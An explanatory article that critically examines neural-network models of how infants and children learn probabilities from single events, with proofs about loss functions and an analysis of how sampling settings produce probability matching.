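# Neural networks trained on frequencies as models of human probability judgment

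## The behaviour to be explained and the kinds of model

Some psychologists use small artificial neural networks to explain how people learn probabilities and act on them. They train the networks on frequency data, a record of single events each coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The record contains no probabilities, so the network learns to estimate them from how often events happen. Researchers then compare the network's behaviour with that of infants, children or adults who faced a similar task.

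Much of the motivation for these models comes from research on infants. The developmental psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder thought that probabilistic reasoning begins at around age seven. Experiments published since 2008 suggest that babies of 6 to 12 months already respond to the proportions of coloured objects in a container, years before they can count or divide. Shultz and Nobandegani (2021), in *A Computational Model of Infant Learning and Reasoning with Probabilities*, built a network model to show how babies could do this without these skills. The evidence is not secure, since Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020), in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, found that 12-month-olds chose at chance in a similar test.

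Adults often do badly with probabilities, even though infants seem to handle them well. The review *Infant Statisticians* discusses this apparent contradiction at length. Schulze and Hertwig (2021), in *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, argue that a good part of it comes from the way experimenters present the task. Babies watch objects come out of a box, whereas adults in the best-known studies read a paragraph that states the numbers. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman collected more than a dozen biases of judgment in a 1974 article, and all but two of the tasks behind them relied on written or spoken description alone. Earlier experimenters had more often let adults see the evidence arrive piece by piece, and a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians.

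Schulze and Hertwig do not think that presentation explains everything, but their distinction limits what the network models can explain. A network that learns from events is a model of learning by watching, so it cannot by itself account for a mistake someone makes on a word problem.

### Estimating, choosing and stating

A person can estimate a probability, make a choice based on it, or state it as a number. Someone who does one of these well may do the others badly. For example, a baby can choose between two cups by crawling towards one, without stating a probability, and a gambler may know the odds exactly and still bet badly.

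The literature often confuses estimating probabilities with choosing between options, usually when it uses the term "probability matching". Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, apply the term both to a network whose output comes to equal the true probability of an event, which is an estimate, and to people who spread their choices in proportion to the odds. *A Computational Model of Children's Learning and Use of Probabilities* (2023) treats matching as a decision strategy, and the term is best kept for that. As Kharratzadeh and Shultz themselves point out, someone who knows the odds can always pick the most likely option or can vary their picks to match the odds.

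### Matching and maximizing

*Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes a game that shows the difference between probability matching and maximizing. On each trial either a green or a red light comes on, and the player earns a small sum for predicting the colour correctly. The order is random, but green comes on 70% of the time. Many players match, predicting green on about 70% of trials and red on the rest, whereas a player who maximizes predicts green every time.

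Maximizing is right 70% of the time. A matcher says "green" on 70% of trials and is right on 70% of those, then says "red" on 30% of trials and is right on 30% of those:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

So matching is right 58% of the time, and over ten trials the matcher can expect 5.8 correct predictions against the maximizer's 7. More generally, if green has probability *p* and the player predicts green on a share *q* of trials, the expected accuracy is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). When *p* is above one half, this rises steadily with *q*, so it is highest when the player always predicts green (*q* = 1).

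The calculation assumes that the probability stays the same and that earlier lights don't help predict later ones. If the sequence had a hidden pattern, a player who found it could beat 70%, and some researchers think that matchers are looking for one.

People match even when they don't have to learn the odds. In one of Koehler and James's experiments, participants guessed which cup in each of ten pairs hid a dollar coin. They knew the experimenter had placed each coin by rolling a ten-sided die with seven faces of one colour and three of the other. Matching and maximizing were still the two most common responses. Afterwards, more than 40% of the matchers picked maximizing when asked which of the two strategies would earn more. A model that correctly estimates the probability as 0.7 therefore still needs a rule for turning that estimate into a choice before it can explain matching.

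### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A base rate is how common a category or outcome is before any specific evidence is considered. In Kahneman and Tversky's engineer–lawyer problem, from 1973, participants read a short description of someone drawn at random from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, so the base rate of engineers was 30%. They then judged the probability that the person was an engineer.

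Bayes' rule gives the way to combine a base rate with evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*,

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ [the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses]

P(*h*) is the prior probability, here the base rate. P(*d* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(*h* | *d*), is the posterior probability.

Suppose that the description fits 80% of engineers and 20% of lawyers. Multiplying by the base rates gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "engineer" and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for "lawyer". The posterior probability of "engineer" is therefore 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. In a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the description fits 24 engineers and 14 lawyers, so 24 of the 38 people it fits are engineers. Schulze and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis in which the share of participants who solved such problems was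 about 20 percentage points higher when the problems used counts like these than when they used conditional probabilities.

Base-rate neglect means giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires. Kharratzadeh and Shultz show that ignoring the base rate completely amounts to treating all the hypotheses as equally common beforehand. In the example, this gives 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Neglect can also be partial. Someone who reasons as if the group held 40 engineers and 60 lawyers arrives at about 73%, which lies between the correct answer and the 80% produced by total neglect.

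The original problem gave no figures for how well the description fitted each profession, so it has no single correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky could still detect base-rate neglect because other participants were told that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. With the invented likelihoods above, that change should raise the answer from 63% to 90%, whereas a person who ignores base rates would answer 80% both times.

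Here too, it matters whether people choose an answer or state a probability. If asked only which profession is more likely, a Bayesian who puts the probability of engineer at 63% and someone who ignores the base rate entirely and puts it at 80% would both say "engineer". The error would show only in the second person's stated probability.

### Networks and samples

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight. *Connectionism and the Emergence of Mind* (Flusberg and McClelland, 2014) introduces the subject with feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction. Input units represent the situation, output units give the network's response, and any units in between are called hidden units.

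Each unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection and adds up the products. An S-shaped function then converts the total to an activation between 0 and 1. In Shultz and Nobandegani's model that function is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), so a total of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, 1.39 gives 0.8 and −1.39 gives 0.2. An output on this scale can serve directly as a probability.

Hidden units let a network's output depend on its input in more complicated ways. Shultz and Nobandegani trained networks on three jars in which the target colour made up 20%, 50% and 30% of the objects. Networks with hidden units learned all three percentages, while those without them gave the average, 33%, for every jar.

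The network learns by changing its weights to reduce error. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the output and what happened, summed over all the training examples. If the output is 0.6, an example adds 0.16 when the event happens (a target of 1) and 0.36 when it does not (a target of 0). For a handful of five balls, four of them red, the training set has five examples for "red", four with a target of 1 and one with a target of 0, so the proportion 0.8 never appears in the data.

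A trained network of this sort is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so many of these models add sampling, which means drawing an outcome at random according to the learned probabilities. If the output for green is 0.7, a computer can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and predict green whenever the number is below 0.7. Sampling once per trial produces matching in the long run, while always choosing the option with the higher output produces maximizing from the same network.

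Psychologists reported probability matching in the early 1950s, in experiments on guessing which of two outcomes would come next, and theorists proposed simple rules by which reward could strengthen a choice. Mathematical models of neural networks date from 1943 and 1958, but they became prominent in psychology only in the 1980s, through connectionism, also called parallel distributed processing. In 1994 Shumeet Baluja and Scott Fahlman introduced sibling-descendant cascade-correlation (SDCC), a learning algorithm that starts with no hidden units and adds them as needed. Kharratzadeh and Shultz used it to learn probabilities from events coded 1 or 0. They added a rule that stops learning when progress stalls, because error never falls to zero when the events are random. Shultz and Nobandegani then combined SDCC with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that draws samples by a guided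 random walk, and named the result the Neural Probability Learner and Sampler (NPLS). *A Computational Model of Children's Learning and Use of Probabilities* extended NPLS to school-age children.

### Levels of explanation

Whether Bayes' rule and a neural network are rival theories of the same behaviour depends on what each is meant to explain. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the steps and representations that produce an answer. The implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

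In the game with the lights, the problem at the computational level is to make as many correct predictions as possible, and the ideal solution is to maximize. At the algorithmic level, a player might keep a running tally of greens and reds, shift an expectation slightly after each light, or recall a few recent trials and base the prediction on them. At the implementational level, the question is how neurons store the tally or the expectation.

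Bayesian models of thought mostly belong to the computational level, and critics complain that they don't explain how people acquire the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule. Kharratzadeh and Shultz offer their network as an answer and place it at the implementational level, which claims too much. Flusberg and McClelland advise against equating a network's units with individual neurons, and prefer to treat a few units as representing the combined effect of a great many cells. On that view, models like NPLS are mainly proposals about the steps of learning, with some general resemblance to the brain.

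Shultz and Nobandegani aim only for computational sufficiency. They try to show that a mechanism can produce the behaviour, and they accept that other mechanisms might produce it too. The Bayesian description can also still be useful if a network succeeds. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues more generally that an account in terms of symbols and rules can remain useful at the computational level even if networks are right about the algorithm.

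### What the network learns from

"Trained on data" can mean three things in this field, and the value of a match with human behaviour depends on which one applies.

NPLS learns from events in the world. For the game with the lights, it would learn from a sequence such as green, green, red, green, and its output would approach 0.7 because green comes on 70% of the time. The training data include no human responses, although researchers may still use human results to adjust the model's settings.

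Large language models learn mainly from text, including computer code and mathematics. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's three levels to them, much as psychologists do with people. Text can describe a die with seven green faces, but it can also describe how people reason about dice, and some of it reports the same experiments that psychologists later give the model. A language model that makes a human-looking error may therefore have learned it from people's writing.

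Other networks learn from records of people's choices, so the target in each training example is what a participant chose, regardless of what the light did. If the participants match, such a network will give 0.7 for green, as would a network trained on the lights. But its output is the chance that a person says "green", whereas the output of the network trained on the lights is the chance that the light is green. If every participant began to maximize, the output of a network retrained on their choices would rise towards 1, while the output of the network trained on the lights would stay at 0.7.

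A network trained on people's choices is trained to match them, so researchers have to test it on choices kept out of the training set. A network trained only on the lights has no human choices to copy. If it still reproduces what people do, the explanation must lie in the events, the learning procedure, the rule for choosing, or the settings its designers picked.

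## Proofs: why training on single events yields probabilities

A network that sees only 1s and 0s can end up giving a proportion because of the way its training measures error. Suppose that an event happened on N₁ occasions and did not happen on N₀, and that nothing in the input distinguishes one occasion from another. The network then has to give the same output, *x*, every time. Its squared error is

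E = N₁(*x* − 1)² + N₀*x*²

The first term covers the occasions with a target of 1 and the second those with a target of 0. At the minimum the slope of this curve, 2N₁(*x* − 1) + 2N₀*x*, is zero. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = N₁ ÷ (N₁ + N₀)

This is the proportion of occasions on which the event happened. Shultz and Nobandegani use this derivation to explain why NPLS learns probabilities.

For an event that happened three times and failed to happen once, the error is 3(*x* − 1)² + *x*². An output of 0 gives an error of 3, and outputs of 0.5 and 1 both give 1. The error is lowest when the output is 0.75, where the error is also 0.75. The three occurrences are then each 0.25 above the output and the single non-occurrence is 0.75 below it, so the gaps cancel.

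The same reasoning applies to more than two outcomes. For a jar of red, white and blue balls, the target for the "red" output is 1 for each red ball and 0 for every other ball, and the best output is the number of red balls divided by the total.

### The theorem and its assumption

Kharratzadeh and Shultz prove a more general version, in which an input can combine several variables, such as the month and the type of weather. Each training example pairs an input with a 1 or a 0, and each input has a fixed probability of being paired with a 1. They prove that any learning algorithm that minimizes the squared error will make the output for each input equal to that probability.

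The proof has two steps. First, the derivation above, applied to each input separately, shows that the best output is the average of the 1s and 0s that accompanied that input. Second, by the law of large numbers, this average approaches the true probability as the number of observations grows.

Only the first step holds exactly for finite data. If the true probability is 0.7, the proportion in ten observations typically differs from it by about 0.14, and the proportion in a thousand by about 0.014. A perfectly trained network reproduces the proportion in its data, including any sampling error.

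The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum, and it doesn't show that any particular network will. The proof chooses the best output for each input separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all its inputs, so a change that improves one output can make another worse. Kharratzadeh and Shultz point out that their theorem places no restriction on the network's structure or learning algorithm. No restriction is needed because the theorem already assumes that training succeeds, and they turn to SDCC for a way to reach the minimum.

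### How the result depends on the loss

A loss is a formula that scores an output against its target. Squared error is one common loss. Another is cross-entropy, which equals −ln *x* when the event happens and −ln(1 − *x*) when it does not. Its total over the training cases is −N₁ ln *x* − N₀ ln(1 − *x*). The slope of this total is zero when N₁ ÷ *x* = N₀ ÷ (1 − *x*), which again gives *x* = N₁ ÷ (N₁ + N₀).

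Absolute error, the distance between output and target, instead drives the output to 1 if the event happens more than half the time and to 0 if it happens less than half the time. With three occurrences and one non-occurrence, for example, the total error for an output *x* is 3(1 − *x*) + *x*, or 3 − 2*x*. This falls as *x* rises, so the best output is 1. A network trained this way on the game with the lights would learn that green is the better bet but not that it comes up 70% of the time, so sampling from its output would not produce probability matching.

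In *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990) analysed losses that raise the distance between the output and the outcome to some power. Only the power 2 gives the true probability. Powers between 1 and 2 push the output towards 0 or 1, and higher powers push it towards 0.5. For the event that happened three times out of four, a power of 1.5 gives an output of 0.9 and a power of 4 gives about 0.59.

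The result holds for any model flexible enough to produce the average of the targets, not only for neural networks. Miller, Goodman and Smyth (1993), in *On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities*, worked out which losses lead to that average. Squared error and cross-entropy are two of the simplest. In their example, 90 out of 100 patients with a certain symptom have a disease, and a model trained on the 100 records with a suitable loss gives 0.9. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a Posteriori Probabilities* reports simulations in which two kinds of neural network and a polynomial model all gave good estimates of the probabilities.

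Shultz and Nobandegani call the probabilities in NPLS emergent because the training data contain only single events. That description is fair, but the choice of squared error already determines what a successful learner will output. They acknowledge that the principle is already established in statistics, and claim only that, as far as they know, they are the first to use it to model how infants learn probabilities.

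### Earlier proofs

White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, and Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, treated network training as a form of regression, which estimates the average outcome for each input. When the outcomes are 1s and 0s, that average is a probability. According to Kharratzadeh and Shultz, both works showed that networks with a single hidden layer can learn such averages under certain assumptions. This is harder to prove than Kharratzadeh and Shultz's own theorem, since it concerns whether a network can reach the right answer. White cautioned that his analysis gave little guidance on how to achieve this learning in practice, or on how large a network should be for a given set of data.

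Hampshire and Pearlmutter proved that a network classifier's outputs approach the posterior probabilities of the categories. They traced the idea to an earlier proof by Richard Duda and Peter Hart for a simple network without hidden units. Hampshire and Pearlmutter's proof uses targets of 1 and 0, as Kharratzadeh and Shultz's model does, so Kharratzadeh and Shultz are mistaken to say that their model differs from this work by not needing explicit probabilities as inputs.

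The earlier researchers say more about what can go wrong. Hampshire and Pearlmutter require a network with enough capacity and a very large number of independent examples, and note that in practice there are rarely enough examples. With too few, a flexible network learns chance patterns in its sample. Geman and colleagues likewise note that flexible learners in general get arbitrarily close to the truth given enough data, but may need a great deal of it even for a rough approximation.

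### The delta rule

The proofs identify the best output without describing how a learner gets there. The simplest procedure is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. After each event, every weight changes by

learning rate × (target − output) × activation of the input unit

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If a single input always has an activation of 1, and the output equals that input's weight, the rule moves the output a fixed fraction of the way towards each target. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an output of 0.5, an occurrence raises the output to 0.55 and a non-occurrence lowers it to 0.45. For an output unit with an S-shaped function, the change that reduces squared error fastest also includes the factor output × (1 − output), which makes learning slow when the output is close to 0 or 1.

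If the event happens with probability *p* and the learning rate is 0.1, the output *x* changes in this simple case by an average of 0.1 × (*p* − *x*), which is zero only when *x* equals *p*. But each new event still moves the output, so it keeps fluctuating around *p*, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 when *p* is 0.75. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 but makes learning ten times slower.

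Batch training removes the fluctuation by adding up the corrections for all the training examples before changing any weight, so the order of events makes no difference. One pass through the whole set is called an epoch. NPLS uses batch training.

### How SDCC builds a network

The delta rule adjusts weights in a network that already exists. SDCC, which NPLS uses, also determines how many hidden units the network should have. It is based on an algorithm from *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Fahlman and Lebiere, 1989) that adds hidden units one at a time, each on a new layer. *Reducing Network Depth in the Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture* (Baluja and Fahlman, 1994) modified that algorithm so that it can also place a new unit beside existing ones.

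1. The network starts with input and output units only. In the *output phase*, SDCC adjusts the weights that lead into the output unit so as to reduce the squared error, until progress stalls.
2. In the *input phase*, it creates eight candidate hidden units that receive signals from the network but do not yet affect its output. Four are potential "siblings", for the current highest hidden layer, and four are potential "descendants", for a new layer above it.
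3. SDCC adjusts each candidate's incoming weights so that its activation rises and falls with the network's remaining error as closely as possible.
4. When this too stalls, SDCC installs the best candidate, discards the other seven and freezes the new unit's incoming weights. It then returns to the output phase, where the network can use the new unit to reduce its error.

The score in step 3 is a covariance. If *h* is a candidate's activation for a training example and *e* is the network's error on it, the score for a network with one output is

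C = |Σ(*h* − mean *h*)(*e* − mean *e*)| ÷ Σ(*e* − mean *e*)²

A candidate gets a high score if it is active mainly where the output is too low or mainly where it is too high. SDCC trains only one layer of weights at a time, so it doesn't have to pass error signals backwards through the network, unlike the more common method, backpropagation. Kharratzadeh and Shultz consider this an advantage of SDCC as a model of the brain.

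Under its normal stopping rule, SDCC would never finish learning a probability. It stops when every output is within a set distance of its target. This distance, called the score-threshold, is usually 0.4, and later models use it to represent age. When four balls in five are red, the best output is 0.8, but the target for the ball that isn't red is 0, so the output is off by 0.8. The total squared error for the five balls also cannot fall below 0.8, however many hidden units SDCC adds.

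Kharratzadeh and Shultz therefore use a rule that tracks progress. Learning ends when the error changes by less than a fixed fraction of its current value for a set number of consecutive rounds, called the patience. Shultz and Nobandegani set the fraction at 1% and the patience at 2. They justify the low patience partly by the short time that infants have to look at the objects.

They also tested a patience of 8. Training on a 4:1 jar and a 1:4 jar then took 466 epochs on average instead of 165, and the networks gained 8.1 hidden units instead of 2.55. The estimates hardly changed. For the true value of 0.8, the average output was 0.77 with the higher patience and 0.76 with the lower. Extra units do little harm here because there are only two inputs, and the best output for each is still the observed proportion. With many different inputs and few observations of each, extra units could help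 the network fit chance patterns in the data.

### Two jars and three jars

For two jars a network needs no hidden units. Shultz and Nobandegani number the jars 1 and 2 and feed the number to a single input unit. The output unit also has a bias, a weight from a unit that is always on. To give 0.8 for the 4:1 jar and 0.2 for the 1:4 jar, the total signal reaching the output unit must be ln 4, or 1.386, for the first jar and −1.386 for the second. If *w* is the input weight and *b* the bias,

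*w* + *b* = 1.386

2*w* + *b* = −1.386

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *w* = −2.773, so *b* = 4.159. For jar 1 the total is 4.159 − 2.773 = 1.386, and the S-shaped function turns this into 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.386) = 0.8. For jar 2 the total is 4.159 − 5.545 = −1.386, which gives 0.2.

When Shultz and Nobandegani kept networks from adding hidden units but trained them for long enough, the weights came close to this solution, with an average bias of 4.120 and an average input weight of −2.749. Networks that could add hidden units learned faster.

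Three jars give three equations but only two weights, so in general no exact solution exists. With the jars of 20%, 50% and 30%, networks without hidden units gave 0.33 for every jar. The successful networks recruited four to six hidden units and trained for 307 epochs on average.

Two weights can do slightly better than a flat 0.33. Miller and colleagues show that if a model is too simple to reach the true averages, successful training brings it as close to them as it can get, as measured by the loss. Here the closest outputs are about 0.28, 0.33 and 0.38. Moving from the flat solution to this one lowers the total error by less than 1%, so the stopping rule may have ended training before the networks found it. The theorem's assumption that training reaches the minimum can therefore fail even on a very small problem.

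Shultz and Nobandegani's conclusion that tasks with more than two probabilities require hidden units is too strong. A network without hidden units can learn proportions of 20%, 50% and 80% for jars numbered in that order, using an input weight of 1.386 and a bias of −2.773. If each jar had its own input unit, and therefore its own weight, the network could learn any three proportions. The difficulty with 20%, 50% and 30% arises because the arbitrary jar numbers are placed on a single scale, and the middle jar happens to have the highest proportion.

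### Relearning and scaling

Kharratzadeh and Shultz also tested what happens when the probabilities change. They trained networks on two outcomes with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, then swapped the two values after 400 epochs. The networks had taken about 400 epochs to learn the original probabilities, but they adjusted to the swap in about 70. Kharratzadeh and Shultz explain that a network must first grow large enough for the task, and afterwards needs only small changes. In a second simulation, 20 networks learned a bell-shaped distribution whose centre then moved. Each network had recruited five hidden units before the move and added only one or two after it.

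The authors knew of no precise evidence that people or animals relearn faster in this way, and offered the effect as a prediction. The simulation makes the second task fairly easy, because every epoch after the switch follows the new probabilities. A person has to notice that the odds have changed while still remembering the old events, and the model leaves that problem out.

Problems with more variables can require too many training examples. Kharratzadeh and Shultz trained networks on bell-shaped distributions over one to four variables, each with 21 possible values. The number of input combinations rose from 21 to 194,481 (21⁴), while the median network grew only from 6 units to 16. Training stopped once the outputs had a correlation above 0.7 with the true values, which is a loose standard of success. Ten variables would give 21¹⁰ combinations, about 17 trillion, which they accept is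 too many to train on. They reply that a learner usually needs only a small part of the space. That may well be true of people, but the model then needs an account of how a learner comes to concentrate on the right part.

### Without counting and dividing

In a shorter paper on NPLS, *Probability Without Counting and Dividing*, Shultz and Nobandegani (2020) argue that babies could find a probability by reducing their prediction errors, instead of counting the events of each kind and dividing by the total.

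They doubt that babies could instead use the approximate number system, a capacity for judging roughly how many things are in view without counting them. Division develops late in childhood, and the infant experiments they model used groups of 4 to 96 objects, whereas studies of the approximate number system in infants had gone no higher than 16. They add that the system is imprecise, while NPLS estimates probabilities very accurately. This last argument is weak because a network's accuracy is no evidence that babies' estimates are equally accurate.

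The claim about counting and dividing is correct in a narrow sense, since no unit in NPLS keeps a tally of red balls and no step divides one tally by another. But batch training adds up the errors over every ball before it changes a weight, so the number of balls of each colour enters the calculation one ball at a time. For a 4:1 jar and an output of 0.5, the gaps between target and output sum to 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and for an 8:2 jar they sum to 3. Training then moves the output towards the point where 4(1 − *x*) = *x*. Solving that equation amounts to dividing 4 by 5, which the network does by gradual adjustment.

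Before training, the modellers also turn the jar into a list with exactly one training example for each ball, which is the first thing that counting requires. Shultz and Nobandegani acknowledge that NPLS presupposes a basic notion of an object, and they cite research suggesting that young infants have one.

The amount of practice is harder to defend. Over an average of 165 epochs on two jars of five balls, the network sees 1,650 examples, always in exactly the right proportions. The infants may have had only a few seconds to look, according to the paper itself. A delta-rule learner that started from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 and saw each of the five balls in the 4:1 jar once would end at 0.60 if the odd ball came last and at 0.64 if it came first. That would be enough to favour the better jar, but well short of 0.8.

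Shultz and Nobandegani answer part of this objection in their later paper. They doubt that babies take in every object, so they reran four simulations with the ratios reduced to the smallest whole numbers, for example 3:1 in place of 12:4. The networks learned about equally well, and their outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the true probabilities. Training was shorter than with the full ratios in two simulations and not detectably shorter in the other two. Small samples are therefore enough if they have exactly the same proportions as the jar, but real samples often do not. Someone who notices five balls at random in a large jar that is 80% red will see four red and one white only about 41% of the time, and five red about 33% of the time.

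The best output depends only on the proportion of red balls, so it is 0.8 for both a jar of 4:1 and a jar of 400:100. Shultz and Nobandegani see this as a strength, because the model responds to proportions and ignores raw numbers. This is right when the learner can see everything in the jar, since the chance of drawing a red ball is then the same in both cases, but it is a shortcoming when the balls are a sample from a jar whose contents are hidden, because five balls give much less evidence about the jar than 500 do. A Bayesian who initially treated every proportion as equally likely would estimate 0.71 after the small sample, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and 0.80 after the large one, with a standard deviation of 0.02. NPLS does not output a standard deviation, so it cannot show how confident a learner should be.

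The broader defence of NPLS is that it is claimed only to be computationally sufficient, and that it relies on abilities babies plausibly have. The proofs strongly support the claim of sufficiency, but they also limit what the model's accuracy can show, because every learner that minimizes squared error on the same events gives the same estimates. A match between those estimates and a baby's behaviour therefore cannot show which of these learners the baby resembles. Evidence for that has to come from differences between the learners, such as how fast they learn, whether the order of events matters, and what mistakes they make when learning is incomplete.

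## From a learned probability to a choice: the sampling step

A network trained on two jars of balls may estimate the chance of drawing a red ball as 0.75 for the first jar and 0.25 for the second. Kharratzadeh and Shultz turn these estimates into a choice of jar by adding random noise to the network's output, while Shultz and Nobandegani do so by drawing samples with MCMC. In both cases the choices match the probabilities only if the modellers pick suitable settings.

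### A threshold unit with noise

Kharratzadeh and Shultz pass the network's estimate, *v*, to one more unit. This unit adds a random number to *v*, drawn from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a mean of zero. It responds with 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, τ, and with 0 otherwise. If the noise has a standard deviation of γ, then

P(response = 1) = Φ((*v* − τ) ÷ γ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

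They state that for suitable settings this probability is close to *v* itself, and they illustrate the point with a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.35. The printed threshold is probably a slip, because with those values even an output of 1 would produce a response only half the time. A threshold of 0.5 with the same noise does work:

| Network output | Response rate, τ = 1 | Response rate, τ = 0.5 |
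|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

The amount of noise also has to be right. With a threshold of 0.5 and noise of 0.1, an output of 0.75 leads to a response 99% of the time, which is close to maximizing. With noise of 1, it leads to a response only 60% of the time. Kharratzadeh and Shultz emphasize that their units are deterministic, but all the randomness in the choice comes from the added noise. They don't explain where that noise comes from or why it should be a particular size.

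### How NPLS picks a jar

NPLS works backwards from the wanted outcome to the input most likely to produce it. The method comes from Nobandegani and Shultz (2017), in *Converting Cascade-Correlation Neural Nets into Probabilistic Generative Models*, who wanted trained networks to generate new examples of a category as well as recognize them. It gives every possible input a weight that depends on how close the network's output for that input is to the wanted output:

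p(X | Y) ∝ exp(−β(Y − f(X))²)

Here X is the input (the number of the jar), f(X) is the network's output for it, and Y is the target output, which is 1 for a red ball. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The damping factor β sets how heavily the formula penalizes an output far from the target. Shultz and Nobandegani set β to 2 in their simulations of infants.

For outputs of 0.75 and 0.25, the weight of the first jar is exp(−2 × 0.25²) = 0.88 and that of the second is exp(−2 × 0.75²) = 0.32. Dividing each weight by their sum would turn them into probabilities. That is easy for two jars but impractical when the number of possible inputs is enormous. MCMC avoids the sum by comparing only two weights at a time. It wanders from one candidate to another in such a way that, in the long run, the time it spends on each is proportional to its weight. NPLS uses a version called the Metropolis–Hastings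 algorithm:

1. Start with either jar.
2. Propose one of the two jars at random, with equal chances.
3. Divide the weight of the proposed jar by the weight of the current one.
4. If the result is 1 or more, move to the proposed jar. If it is less than 1, move with that probability and otherwise stay.
5. Record the current jar as a sample and return to step 2.

A proposed move from the second jar to the first always succeeds, while the reverse move succeeds with a probability of 0.32 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.36. The walk therefore spends most of its time on the first jar. The earliest samples depend on where the walk began, so users normally discard them as "burn-in".

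The long-run result has a simple form. The probability of choosing the first jar is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the network's outputs for the two jars, this works out as

P(choose jar 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(2 − *p*₁ − *p*₂)))

This logistic rule uses the same S-shaped function as the network's units. For 0.75 against 0.25 with β = 2, the exponent is −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1, and the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. With the average outputs that Shultz and Nobandegani report for four pairs of jars, the rule gives 0.72, 0.77, 0.68 and 0.56, which are exactly the rates at which their sampler chose the better jar.

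### What β does

When β is 0, both jars have a weight of 1 and NPLS is equally likely to choose either. As β grows, it chooses the better jar more often. The table shows how often NPLS chooses the better option when the two probabilities add up to 1.

| Probability of the better option | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
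| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Under the formula in *Modeling the Learning and Use of Probability Distributions in Chimpanzees and Humans* (Shultz and Nobandegani, 2022), increasing β moves behaviour from chance, through matching at a β of about 2, to maximizing. The paper, however, describes the spectrum as running from matching to maximizing.

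The value 2 follows from the shape of the logistic curve. If the better option has probability *p* and the other has 1 − *p*, the exponent is −β(2*p* − 1). The logistic function is almost a straight line near its midpoint, so the probability of choosing the better option there is roughly ½ + β(2*p* − 1)/4. Matching requires this probability to equal *p*, or ½ + (2*p* − 1)/2, which happens only if β = 2.

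Shultz and Nobandegani use this value for all their infant simulations without deriving or justifying it. Nobandegani and Shultz had used values of 1, 10 and 20 on other tasks. In one of those tasks, samples generated with β = 1 too often fell outside the wanted category, and β = 10 worked better. In the jar task, β = 10 would have made NPLS a maximizer.

Even with β = 2, the matching is only approximate. If one jar holds only red balls and the other has none, a network that has learned this perfectly still picks the wrong jar 12% of the time. The match can also be poor when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. For such cases, the modellers define matching as choosing the better jar with probability *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂). One of their pairs has 8 wanted objects out of 22 in the first jar and 8 out of 80 in the second. Matching would mean choosing the first jar 78% of the time, but NPLS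 chose it 68% of the time. With perfect learning, exact matching would require a β of about 3.2 for this pair and about 2.4 for jars of 80% and 60%, so no single β produces matching on every problem.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm could avoid this difficulty by using the network's outputs themselves as weights. It would then choose the first jar with probability *p*₁ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂) in every case, with no parameter to set. Bayes' rule gives the same probability that a red ball came from the first jar, if the two jars were equally likely beforehand. Nobandegani and Shultz could not have done this in 2017, because their networks' outputs ran from −0.5 to 0.5 and a weight cannot be negative. The outputs of NPLS lie between 0 and 1, but it still uses the older formula. Its matching therefore depends on a well-chosen β and does not follow from learning or sampling alone.

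*A Computational Model of Children's Learning and Use of Probabilities* attributes some of the differences between age groups to different values of β, but its text does not give those values. On the easiest trials, the simulated older children chose correctly almost every time. With a β of 2, accuracy cannot exceed 88%, so their β must have been higher.

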